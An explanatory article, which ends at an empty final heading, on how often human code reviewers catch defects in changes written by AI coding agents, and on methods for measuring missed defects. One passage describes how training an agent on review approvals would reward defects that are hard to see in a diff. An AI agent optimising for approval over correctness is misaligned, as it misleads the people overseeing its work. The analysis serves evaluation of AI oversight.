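# How well human code review catches defects in AI-generated changes

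## Code review and the changes that agents write

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a piece of software before it is merged. The reviewer looks for mistakes, asks questions, and accepts the change or sends it back. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018), a study of the practice at Google, describes its lightweight, on-screen form as the norm across a wide range of open-source and industrial projects.

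For most of the history of code review, the author of a change was another programmer. Now the author is often a coding agent, an AI system that reads a codebase (all of a program's source files), edits files, runs tests and submits changes with little human direction. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes such an agent as a large language model running in a loop. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task counts as complete. Older coding assistants suggested a line or a block while a programmer typed, whereas an agent takes on the whole task and writes code faster than anyone can read it.

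### One change, from request to merge

Suppose a shop charts its daily sales on an internal web page, and the owner wants to smooth the line by plotting, for each day, the average of the seven days up to it. A programmer writes the request down and assigns it to an agent, which might be Copilot if the team keeps its code on GitHub. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot works in its own temporary environment, where it can explore the code, edit it and run checks. It makes its edits on a branch, a parallel version of the code, so the shared version doesn't change. Each task gets one branch and one pull request, and a session stops after 59 minutes even if the work is unfinished.

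A Real Python tutorial on reviewing agents' code includes a defect that produces no error message. A function that computes moving averages is missing a "+ 1" in its loop count, so it skips the last window. Given the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and a window of two, it returns 1.5 and 2.5 but not 3.5. If an agent made the same mistake when computing seven-day averages over thirty days of sales, the function would return 23 averages instead of 24 (30 − 7 + 1) and omit the one for the most recent week.

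The agent also writes an automated test, a small program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the result with the expected answer. This one feeds in thirty days of sales and checks the first average. That average is correct, so the test passes, but a test that counted the averages would have failed.

Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into the shared code. The pull request's page shows the reviewer a description with room for discussion, the history of the branch, the results of automated checks, and the diff, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. The diff shows which lines were added, removed or altered relative to the old version, and programmers use "diff" and "change" almost interchangeably. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that on Copilot's pull requests, the project's automated workflows do not start by default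 until a person clicks a button to allow them, since they may have access to passwords and other secrets.

The reviewer reads the diff and makes two comments. One is that the agent put the new function in a class called `Helper`, alongside code that sends email and resizes images (another of Real Python's examples). This is a maintainability problem, because it doesn't make the software misbehave but the next programmer will have trouble finding the function or changing it safely. The other comment is about the missing week, which is a defect, meaning a fault that makes software behave wrongly or insecurely.

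GitHub's *Pull request reviews* gives the reviewer three options: to comment without a verdict, to request changes, or to approve, which signals that the changes are ready to merge. This reviewer requests changes and mentions the agent in a comment. The agent moves the function and pushes a correction, which appears in the diff like this, with the old line marked by a minus sign and the new one by a plus:

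```
- for start in range(len(values) - window):
+ for start in range(len(values) - window + 1):
```

The reviewer approves the pull request. If the project requires approvals, GitHub will not count one from the person who assigned the task to Copilot, so a second person also has to review it. Somebody then merges the pull request, which adds the branch's changes to the shared code, and the shop's page starts using them.

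Suppose the reviewer had noticed only the `Helper` class. The agent would have moved the function, the reviewer would have approved the change, and the defect would have escaped, meaning that it passed review and went into the shared code. The pull request would look much the same in both cases, with a round of comments, passing checks and an approval. The outcome, which is what the merged change does in use, would differ. If the defect escapes, the owner sees a line that always stops a day short and may order stock based on it. Somebody may report the fault within a week, or nobody may ever notice. The outcome can disappoint even when the code has no mistake, for instance if the shop closes on Sundays and the owner meant seven trading days.

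### From the inspection meeting to the diff on a screen

Reading code to find faults is much older than the pull request. Michael Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described the IBM procedure that programmers now call formal inspection. It defined an error as any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the expected or specified results, so the missing week would count as an error.

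Fagan thought four people was a good size for an inspection team. The team included the program's designer, coder and tester, plus a moderator who ran the inspection and was ideally someone with special training from an unrelated project. Before the meeting, each member studied the material alone, along with checklists of clues and a ranking of the error types found in recent inspections. At the meeting, a "reader", usually the coder, paraphrased the program, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. Fagan wanted the team to use the meeting only to find errors, not to look for solutions. The moderator recorded each error with its type and severity, produced a written report within a day, and later checked that the author had dealt with every item. If the repairs affected more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again. For systems software,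 Fagan planned on 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, in sessions of no more than two hours.

Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), cite an earlier finding by Votta that scheduling alone wasted 20 percent of the time a traditional inspection took. They defined its replacement, "modern code review", as informal, tool-based and regular. At Microsoft, which they studied, an author picked the reviewers and wrote a message, the tool emailed them, and they attached comments to lines of the diff, sometimes while the author was online and sometimes hours later. The process had no moderator, no designated reader and no required preparation. Google, in its book on software engineering, says that a change there needs only one "looks good to me" by default, although the author must also resolve all comments and get any other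 approvals that company rules require.

The number of defects that inspections caught is a poor guide to how many a reviewer catches today. Inspectors prepared beforehand and met to go through every line together, whereas a reviewer now may open the diff between two other tasks and decide alone how closely to read it. Fagan's teams also inspected a program once it first compiled cleanly, before anyone had tested it, so their counts include errors that automated tests would now catch before a reviewer saw the change.

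### What else review is for

Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft why they reviewed code. Finding defects was ranked first by 44 percent, and "code improvement" by 39 percent. They used "code improvement" to mean changes that affect maintainability rather than correctness, such as making code more readable or consistent and removing dead code.

The remaining motives have more to do with the team than with the code. One senior developer thought that a reviewer who learned nothing about that part of the program could have done a better review. Another developer copied in the whole team's mailing list so that everyone would hear about a change before it went in. Managers wanted reviews to produce "backup developers" for areas that only one or two people understood, and to keep anyone from changing the program in secret. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) adds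 purposes from the wider literature, including recording why a change was made and avoiding changes that stop the program from building.

Review also makes people answerable to each other. Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, liken accountability between human colleagues to a social contract that binds the team as well as the individual. When a language model does the reviewing, they found that engineers answer to their own professional standards instead of to the team. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that reviewers get to know a colleague's strengths and weaknesses, which is harder when an agent writes the code because a language model's competence is uneven and varies from one attempt to the next. Teams also risk losing the mentoring and shared ownership that came with reviewing a colleague's work.

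Catching defects is only one purpose of code review, so a team might find that its reviewers miss many defects and still have good reasons to keep reviewing.

### What an approval leaves open

If a person has read and approved every change an agent made, how much do they know about whether the software works?

Software developers disagree sharply about whether humans should review code that agents write. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes both extremes. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code. The software-security organization OWASP and the Debian project, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, require human review of every pull request, citing security and human responsibility.

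Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that the assurance from human review of agent-written code is illusory. Review was supposed to be an independent check by one person on another's work. But an agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible, consistent code with subtle errors that are hard to see in a diff. Reviewers therefore approve changes because the code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too much effort. Monperrus would have other agents do most reviews and keep people for high-risk changes, novel designs, and code for which a named human must bear legal responsibility.

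Monperrus argues from existing work and reports no new experiment. His argument holds only if people miss many defects in agents' code and AI reviewers (systems that comment on or approve a change, not the agent that wrote it) miss fewer. People could miss many defects without AI reviewers doing any better. Monperrus concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of fault that models of the same family tend to write.

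Even a careful reviewer's approval is only a judgment of a text at one moment, usually by a standard short of perfection. The programmer Simon Willison (2019) quotes Google's guidance that reviewers should generally approve a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, "even if the CL isn't perfect" (a CL, or changelist, is Google's name for a change). A reviewer can follow that rule and still approve a change with known flaws.

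Reviewers can also approve two changes that each look correct but together cause a defect. Suppose that some weeks after the sales chart is fixed, an agent removes days without sales from the underlying list. This diff reads well, as the earlier one did. But the averaging function still takes seven entries at a time, and seven entries now often cover more than seven days.

The question matters in practice because approvals are a convenient score. Fagan insisted that inspection results go to programmers as feedback and that managers never use them to appraise anyone's performance. With agents, review decisions easily become the measure of performance. GitHub shows administrators how many of Copilot's pull requests their teams have merged and the median time to merge, under the heading of pull request "outcomes". It presents these figures as a way to track adoption and throughput, and they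 are reasonable for that purpose, but they don't measure what the software does after the merge. GitHub also invites people to rate Copilot's pull requests with a thumbs up or down, and tells them the ratings help improve Copilot's quality.

An agent can have more of its changes approved than another agent does and still put more defective changes into the shared code. Suppose two agents submit 100 changes each, and reviewers reject only the changes in which they find a defect. Ten of the first agent's changes contain a fairly conspicuous defect, and reviewers catch five. Twenty of the second agent's changes contain a defect but look plausible on the screen, and reviewers catch two. The second agent gets 98 approvals to the first agent's 95, but it has put 18 defective changes into the shared code, compared with the first agent's five.

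A company choosing between the two by approval rate would pick the wrong one. A developer could do more lasting damage by using approvals as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. Training would then favor changes with unnoticed defects as well as correct changes, since both earn the same reward. Ordinary mistakes are enough for this to happen, even if the agent conceals nothing, provided that some kinds are harder to see in a diff than others.

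## Measuring how much a review misses

A team can use the comments saved in its review tool to count the defects reviewers found, but not the ones they missed. If a reviewer finds three defects in a change, the comments look the same whether the change contained three or thirty. A review with no comments may mean that the code was clean or that the reviewer skimmed it.

Larger inspection datasets also lack a count of missed defects. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected data on 2,529 inspections across NASA, including how many defects each one found and how much effort it took, but not how many it missed. Their "defect detection rate" is defects found divided by effort, which measures productivity. Studies also differ in what they count as a defect. A 2006 study at Cisco, described in Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest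 Study on Code Review Ever*, counted any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. By that rule, moving a function out of the `Helper` class counts as much as restoring the missing week in the sales chart.

### Three ratios

```
detection rate       = defects found / defects present
false-alarm rate     = false alarms / all defects reported
found-defect density = 1,000 × defects found / lines read
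```

Suppose a 400-line change contains 10 defects, and the reviewer reports eight problems, six of which are real. The detection rate is 60 percent, the false-alarm rate is 25 percent, and the found-defect density is 15 per thousand lines. Suppose another 400-line change contains 30 defects, and the reviewer finds nine. The found-defect density rises to 22.5 per thousand lines, but the detection rate halves to 30 percent and the reviewer misses 21 defects.

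Found-defect density is the number of defects per thousand lines of code multiplied by the fraction that reviewers detect. A review log records only the product, so if found-defect density halves after a team starts using agents to write its code, the agents may be writing code with fewer defects, or the reviewers may be missing a larger share of them.

The false-alarm rate matters because a reviewer who rejects everything never misses a defect. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) showed AI reviewers correct and faulty versions of 114 hardware designs, one version at a time, and asked them to accept or reject each. GPT-4.1 accepted 2 percent of the faulty versions but rejected 59 percent of the correct ones. Mahmud's false-alarm rate is the share of correct versions that were rejected, which suits a test with one verdict per version. Reviewers of a diff report individual problems, and the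 problems they rightly didn't report can't be counted, so their false-alarm rate is the share of their reports that are wrong, which is not comparable with Mahmud's rate.

### Planting known defects

Experimenters can measure reviewers' detection rate on a known number of defects by seeding the code with defects of their own. They insert, say, 20 defects, record where each one is, and give the code to reviewers who don't have the list. If the reviewers find 12, their detection rate on the seeded defects is 60 percent.

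According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), Mills used the same idea at IBM in 1972 to estimate how many real defects remained in a program under test. Suppose the people who found 12 of the 20 seeded defects also found nine real ones. If those nine are also 60 percent of the real defects, the program had 15 and six remain. This works only if real and seeded defects are equally easy to find, and Musa and colleagues objected that seeded defects are much easier to find.

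Mahmud's experiment supports the objection, at least for AI reviewers. For 42 of the designs, it included one version with a bug that a language model had written by accident and another with a bug made by a small mechanical edit, such as swapping an operator. Twelve models reviewed both versions of each design, missing the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the artificial one in nine of 504. Mahmud suggests this is because the mechanical edit changes one visible token, while the model's own bug sits in code generated to look right. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), on tests of automated bug-finding tools, mentions other signs that a bug is artificial, including odd variable names and logic that doesn't fit the rest of the program. People would probably notice some of these signs too, though neither source tested human reviewers.

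Seeded defects can also be harder to catch than real ones, and some aren't defects at all. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "faulty" designs actually worked correctly and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed, and Mahmud removed them from the main results. An experimenter may also choose faults that a capable programmer could miss without specialist knowledge, such as an outdated encryption method.

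Researchers can avoid artificial-looking defects by putting back real ones. The requirements documents that Briand and colleagues used contained mistakes that their authors had made while writing them or that NASA staff had discovered in later phases. These defects look natural, but the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

The instructions given to reviewers can change how many defects they find. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a 160-line change with two planted security faults. Telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the share who found one fault from 3 to 46 percent, and the other from 21 to 61 percent. Even the group without special instructions knew they were in a study and had been asked to take the review as seriously as possible. Neither is true of a reviewer at work, so an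 experiment in which subjects are told to look for bugs probably overstates what they would find on an ordinary day.

### Comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate how many deer live in a forest by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's use in software inspections to 1992. Each reviewer's list of defects takes the place of one catch, and nobody has to plant defects in the code.

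Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects and reviewer B, working separately, finds 10, and six appear on both lists. B found six of A's 12, or half. If B is no better or worse at finding A's defects than at finding the rest, B's 10 defects are half of the total, so there are 20:

```
estimated total = (A's defects × B's defects) / shared defects
                = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20
```

Together, A and B found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects and missed about four. The estimated detection rates are 60 percent for A, 50 percent for B and 80 percent for the pair.

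The formula is unstable with counts this small, and it divides by zero when the lists have nothing in common. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared six estimators on simulated inspections and preferred Chapman's. It adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which here gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4.

Neither formula solves the main problem, which is that some defects are easier to see than others. Suppose the code also contains ten subtle faults that neither A nor B would notice. The lists still have 12 and 10 entries with six in common, so the estimate is still 20. But the code has 30 defects, and 14 remain unfound instead of four. The overlap measures how thoroughly A and B have covered the defects that people like them can find.

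El Emam and Laitenberger's simulations cover less extreme cases. The simulated code always had 30 defects, and each of two inspectors had a 45 percent chance of finding an easy defect and a 5 percent chance of finding a hard one. When all 30 were easy, the simple formula's median estimate was 29. The median fell to 20 with ten hard defects and to 12 with 20 hard defects. When all 30 were hard, the inspectors usually found no defects in common, so the formula produced no estimate in 924 of 1,000 runs.

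Briand and colleagues found the same tendency when NASA professionals read requirements documents with a known number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates usually came out low. Few teams can put four people on a pull request. When two reviewers get a result of "about four left", it is better read as "four or more", and the pair's 80 percent is better read as a maximum.

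Other errors make the estimate too high. If two of A's 12 defects are false alarms that B didn't report, the correct estimate is 10 × 10 / 6, or about 17, instead of 20. An ordinary pull request causes a similar error, because the second reviewer can see the first one's comments and has no reason to repeat them, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. The method needs two people who review the change without seeing each other's comments.

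An AI reviewer can't simply replace one of the human reviewers. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 software projects for bugs and compared the results with the bugs the maintainers had fixed. Within the same type of bug, separate runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. An estimate of total defects based on two runs of one model would therefore be too low. An estimate based on a person and a model could be too high if each tends to notice defects the other doesn't.

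### Tracing later fixes

A team can also wait for defects to come to light and then work out which reviews missed them. The standard method is the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It works on commits, the saved sets of edits that make up a project's history. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, describe three steps:

1. Find the commits that fixed bugs, by matching commits to reports in the project's bug tracker.
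2. For each line that a fix removed or altered, look up the commit that last changed that line before the fix. In Git, the usual system for storing a project's history, the command for this is `git blame`.
3. Discard commits that could not have caused the bug, such as those made after somebody reported it.

The team then looks up the pull request behind each remaining commit. If a reviewer approved the pull request, the bug counts as an escaped defect. The estimated detection rate is the number of defects found in review divided by the total number of found and escaped defects.

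If the sales chart's missing "+ 1" had got past review, SZZ would handle it well. The fix changes the line with the loop count, and `git blame` identifies the commit in which the agent wrote that line. The later fault, when an agent removed the days without sales, is harder to trace. A programmer might fix it by rewriting the averaging function to select entries by date. SZZ would then trace the rewritten lines to the original function, which was correct when it was written, and miss the change that removed the days.

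Linux developers label their bug fixes with the commit that introduced the bug, which let Lyu and colleagues check six versions of SZZ against 76,046 labelled fixes. Between 40 and 60 percent of the commits SZZ identified had actually introduced the bug, and it found 40 to 60 percent of the commits that had. More than 17 percent of the fixes only added lines, such as a missing check, so SZZ had no old line to trace. In over 13 percent of cases, the commit that introduced the bug and the one that fixed it had no files in common.

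Coding agents are now much better than the original SZZ algorithm at finding the commit that caused a bug. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) used 79 Java bugs whose fixers had named the commit at fault. The bugs came from a collection in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021). The original algorithm found 52 of the 79 commits but also flagged 134 wrong ones. Claude Code, a coding agent that could search the history freely, found 78 percent, and 77 percent of the commits it named were right. Some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the developers' labels. On 67 cases with the labels corrected and the ambiguous ones removed, both figures rose to 94 percent. The ambiguous cases included four like the sales chart, in which one commit contained a hidden weakness and a later one triggered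 it.

Better tracing doesn't help SZZ find bugs that nobody has fixed, because SZZ starts from fixed bug reports, as *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (2021) points out. Bugs can also go undetected for a long time; in a pilot study of 20 Linux kernel bugs, *SyzRetrospector* (2024) found an average delay of 405 days before an automated testing system caught them. Paina and colleagues collected 2,457 bugs that were present in their 20 projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed in the next 18 months. From the pace of these fixes, they estimated that maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten years. On that estimate, 18 months of fixes reveals about a quarter to a third of the bugs that will eventually matter enough to fix. Bugs in a new change may surface faster than these did, because the bugs that were easy to find in the older code were already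 gone.

Undiscovered defects can make the detection rate look much higher than it is. If reviewers found 30 defects and later fixes exposed another 20, the rate appears to be 60 percent. If 40 more lie unnoticed in the code, the true rate is 30 out of 90, or 33 percent. The rate is most overstated for recent changes, because their defects have had the least time to appear. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020) found that models for predicting which code is defective became more accurate when trained without the newest releases. A team comparing agents' changes with older human ones should likewise count defects over the same number of months after each change.

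### Estimating a team's own detection rate

A team that wants a figure for agent-written changes can combine the three methods, with seeding as the main one.

1. Collect defects that agents really made in the team's own code and that people fixed later. Put each one back into a new agent-written change of ordinary size, one defect per change. Check that a purpose-written test fails with the defect and passes without it, and that the project's usual tests don't catch it.
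2. Tell reviewers that seeded changes will appear over the coming months, but not which ones they are. Mix them with the normal work, and have someone outside the review make sure that none gets merged.
3. Count a defect as found only if a comment identifies the actual fault. Mahmud found that one AI reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74 percent of the faulty designs faulty but gave the right reason for only 41 percent. Record false alarms as well.
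4. For a sample of changes, have a second person review independently, and compare the lists.
5. After a year, trace the bug fixes back to the changes that reviewers approved.

The number of seeded defects determines the margin of error. For a detection rate *p* measured on *n* seeded defects, the usual 95 percent margin is

```
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

Suppose reviewers find 30 of 50 seeded defects. Then *p* is 0.6, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.14. The true rate for defects like these is plausibly anywhere from 46 to 74 percent. That range rules out reviewers catching nearly everything, but it is too wide to show whether a new practice has raised the rate by ten points. Reducing the margin to ten points takes about 100 seeded defects, and reducing it to five takes nearly 400. A team that seeds four defects a week would need about six months to reach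 100.

The formula assumes that each defect is a separate trial, so the procedure plants only one per change. If 20 changes contain five defects each, a hurried reviewer may miss all five in a change, so the 100 defects provide less information than 100 separate ones. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports this problem in its own result. When the analysis accounted for defects being clustered in a few cases, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect) rose from 0.017 to 0.0625, above the customary limit of 0.05. Giving most of the seeded changes to one or two reviewers causes the same problem.

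The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for differences between seeded and real defects. The later fixes offer a partial check on those differences. They leave out defects that nobody has noticed, so a detection rate based on them should be too high. If the rate for seeded defects is clearly higher still, the seeded defects are probably too easy to find.

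## How many defects reviewers find

In experiments where the researchers knew what was wrong with the code, the share of reviewers who found a given defect ranged from 3 to 65 percent. Much of that variation comes from the kind of defect and whether the reviewers were thinking about security.

### Reading a program against its specification

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985), Basili and Selby compared code reading with two kinds of testing. The 74 participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who averaged ten years' experience. Everyone used all three methods, each on a different program. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained six to twelve faults each, 34 in total. Programmers had made at least 19 of these faults while writing the code, and the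 experimenters seeded some of the others.

The readers worked alone with the code and its specification. They determined what each small piece of code did, combined the pieces into an account of the whole program, and compared that account with the specification. This is much closer to preparing for one of Fagan's inspections than to skimming a diff, though the readers never held a meeting. The code had no comments, which Basili and Selby considered a worst case for reading.

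On average, a reader found 54 percent of the faults in a program. People who tested the program against its specification found about 55 percent, and people who wrote tests to execute every statement found 41 percent. Among the professionals, the detection rate for reading was 16 percentage points higher than the average for the two testing methods. The professionals averaged 50 percent across all three methods, so they must have found about 60 percent by reading. But they preferred testing against the specification because they thought it worked best.

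Readers' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so it was not unusual for a reader to find as few as a quarter of the faults or as many as four-fifths. Experience explained little of this variation. Across all three methods, the correlation between years of professional experience and faults found was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The professionals also overestimated how much they had found. After each session they guessed, on average, that they had found 75 percent of the faults, but the true figure across the three methods was 50 percent. Readers' guesses tracked their results more closely than testers' did, with a correlation of 0.79. A reader who feels unsure has therefore probably found less than one who feels confident, but either may have found less than they think.

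*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) quotes an estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews in general catch 60 percent of a product's defects. That is close to the rate for professional readers, but it is the combined result of all of a project's reviews, not the share one person finds.

### Reviewing a change on a screen

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran an experiment closer to present-day review. They asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years' professional experience, to review a Java change of about 140 lines in an online tool that looked like Gerrit, a popular review system. The change dealt with employees' vacations. Every copy contained an ordinary bug, in which the code mishandled an unusual case, and one of two security faults, chosen at random.

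In 80 copies, the security fault was an SQL injection. The program put an employee ID supplied by the user straight into a database query, so an attacker could enter part of a query instead of an ID and the database would run it. In the other 66 copies, the program multiplied the number of vacation days an employee wanted to buy by the price per day without rejecting negative numbers, so an employee could enter one and receive a credit instead of a charge.

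Of the 80 reviewers given code with the SQL injection, 52 (65 percent) found it. Of the 66 given code with the missing check, 14 (21 percent) found it. All 146 reviewers were given code with the ordinary bug, and 76 (52 percent) found it.

The experimenters then mentioned security for the first time, telling the reviewers that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and inviting those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen more people found the injection and seven more found the missing check. The remaining 60, or 41 percent of all participants, never found the vulnerability in their copy.

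People who often reviewed code did better, as did people who said they considered vulnerabilities while programming. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. The experimenters also found no significant link between catching the ordinary bug and catching the security fault, so a team can't assume that a reviewer who is good at one is good at the other.

These rates may overstate how many defects reviewers find in everyday work, because the experimenters excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review, whereas a reviewer at work who skims a change can still approve it. But Braz and colleagues point out that people may pay more attention to their own project, where more is at stake.

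The table also includes the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues on security instructions. When a rate is for a single planted defect, it is the share of reviewers who found that defect.

| Kind of review | Study | Reviewers | Code | Defects present | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reading, as for a formal inspection | Basili and Selby | 74 students and professionals | Four programs of 145–365 lines, with specifications | 6–12 faults per program | 54% on average (standard deviation 29 points) |
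| Present-day review | Braz and colleagues (2021) | 80 | 137-line change | SQL injection | 65% |
| Present-day review | Braz and colleagues (2021) | 66 | 145-line change | Missing check on a number | 21% |
| Present-day review | Braz and colleagues (2021) | All 146 | Both versions of the change | Ordinary bug | 52% |
| Present-day review | Braz and colleagues (2022) | Those of 150 without security instructions | 160-line change | Two security faults | 3% and 21% |
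| Present-day review | Braz and colleagues (2022) | Those of 150 with security instructions | 160-line change | The same two faults | 46% and 61% |

### The defects that reviewers miss most

Missing code is hard to notice in a diff because there is no line to look at. Basili and Selby's readers, who had a specification of what the program should do, still detected 56 percent of the faults where a programmer had left something out, compared with 54 percent of the rest. The reviewers of the vacation change had no separate specification, and four out of five overlooked the missing check. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare strictly, but it seems likely that people notice an omission mainly when they have a description of what to expect.

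The SQL injection was also a failure to check what a user had typed, but it was visible in the code as a query assembled from pieces of text, a pattern programmers know from textbooks. When Braz and colleagues asked people how they had found it, the most frequent answer was that this kind of fault is common and easy to notice.

Other faults are visible only to someone who knows code outside the diff. In the sales chart example, the later change that removed days without sales read well, and only a reviewer who remembered the averaging function would have objected. Basili and Selby have some indirect evidence on such faults. Their readers found 71 percent of faults in calculations, but only 47 percent of "interface" faults, in which part of a program is written on a wrong assumption about something outside it. Dependence on other code can't fully explain the gap, since the readers found even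 fewer (43 percent) of the faults in the order in which a program carries out its steps. But these readers had the entire program, while a reviewer with only a diff may never see the code that the change conflicts with.

The vacation experiment doesn't measure this difficulty, because the change itself contained everything a reviewer needed. Most people still missed the unchecked number, and even fewer would probably have caught it if the function had looked harmless on its own and the danger had come from another file.

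Reviewers often miss security faults because they aren't looking for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they focus on during code review, and only nine of about 180 mentioned security. After security came up in the survey, 111 said they always considered it. In the vacation experiment, people who found the injection only after the warning said they had needed a reminder to think about security. One had been looking mainly for good programming practices the first time.

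A warning doesn't help reviewers who can't recognize the fault. Of the 66 reviewers whose change had the missing check, 45 still hadn't found it after the warning. Eight people mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, and six said they lacked the knowledge or experience. Braz and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people reviewed web applications specifically for security and were still not very effective.

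Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) note in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* that many open-source projects require code review and still discover large numbers of vulnerabilities after release. They studied Chromium OS, an operating system whose developers must have their changes reviewed.

### What reviewers find instead

Most of the defects that reviewers find are maintainability problems. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 findings from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three-quarters of them did not affect the software's visible behavior, and the researchers called these "evolvability defects". They defined a defect broadly, as anything that the review team agreed was a departure from good quality.

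They cite a similar result from Siy and Votta, who studied 130 inspection sessions. Of the issues raised, 60 percent concerned maintainability, 18 percent were faults that would make the system fail, and 22 percent were false alarms. Excluding false alarms, 77 percent of the issues concerned maintainability.

Review comments are an imperfect record of what a review achieves, because authors ignore some of them and also fix things that nobody mentioned. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) therefore compared the code before and after review. It considered more than 30 projects that claimed to review their code, but only two reviewed every change: ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules.

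The researchers classified more than 1,400 edits that programmers made to code under review. Again, about three-quarters concerned maintainability. Edits to code comments made up 20 percent of the total, and renaming another 10 percent. Depending on the sample, programmers discarded 7 to 35 percent of reviewers' comments, and 10 to 22 percent of the edits were not prompted by a review comment.

Maintainability problems can slow down later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same job but differed in how well their code was structured. Programmers took 28 percent longer to add features to the worse-structured one and 36 percent longer to fix errors in it.

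The three-to-one ratio covers only what reviewers found, so it doesn't show how many defects they missed.

### The dispute over whether reviews find bugs

In the 2015 Microsoft paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford report that only about 15 percent of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. They treat the small share of comments about defects as a reason to doubt the value of review, and argue that reviews often miss functional problems that should block a change.

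Their complaint is partly about the time review takes. Developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and the median change waited about 24 hours for all its approvals. Reviewers also have to interrupt other work, and an author who waits a long time for comments may introduce new defects when returning to the code. The paper questions whether every change deserves the same review and asks for more precise guidance on where review is worth the time.

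It also reports that developers considered only 33 percent of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer had not seen that part of the program before. By a reviewer's third review of the same part, the share was about 67 percent, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average. The share of useful comments fell as a review included more files, although the decline became noticeable only at 20 or more.

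Usefulness ratings don't measure how many defects reviewers find, because an author may find advice about a confusing name useful and can't rate a comment that the reviewer failed to write. The figures fit the idea that reviewers need to know more than the diff contains, and they suggest that people acquire that knowledge quickly.

*Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply on the software blog Entropic Thoughts, objects that the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate. It adds that if reviews had four comments on average, more than half of them would include one about a defect. That estimate is slightly too high. If every review had four comments and each had an independent 15 percent chance of being about a defect, the share would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 percent. Even so, if reviewers mentioned a possible defect in nearly half of all changes, it would be hard to claim that they don't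 find bugs.

The blog mainly argues that review finds defects quickly. Citing the book *Making Software* (2010), it estimates that a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of reviewing in a day, if they read fewer than about 50 lines in that time.

Basili and Selby measured a slower rate, but their professionals still found more faults an hour by reading (3.3) than by either kind of testing (1.8 each). A reader has also located the fault in the code, whereas a tester who sees a wrong result still has to search for its cause. Students found 1.9 faults an hour by reading in one group and about 0.6 in the other, and neither rate differed significantly from the rates for testing.

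*A comparison of software verification techniques*, from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, also concluded that code reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost. This may not be independent evidence, because the professionals in Basili and Selby's study worked on satellite software for NASA.

The reply is right that the Microsoft figures don't show a low detection rate, and the better evidence supports its claim about the effort review takes. But reviewers can find defects quickly and still miss many. Basili and Selby gave professionals programs with about nine faults each on average. Those who read the code found about five of the nine on average, and found them faster than testers did.

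### What range the evidence supports

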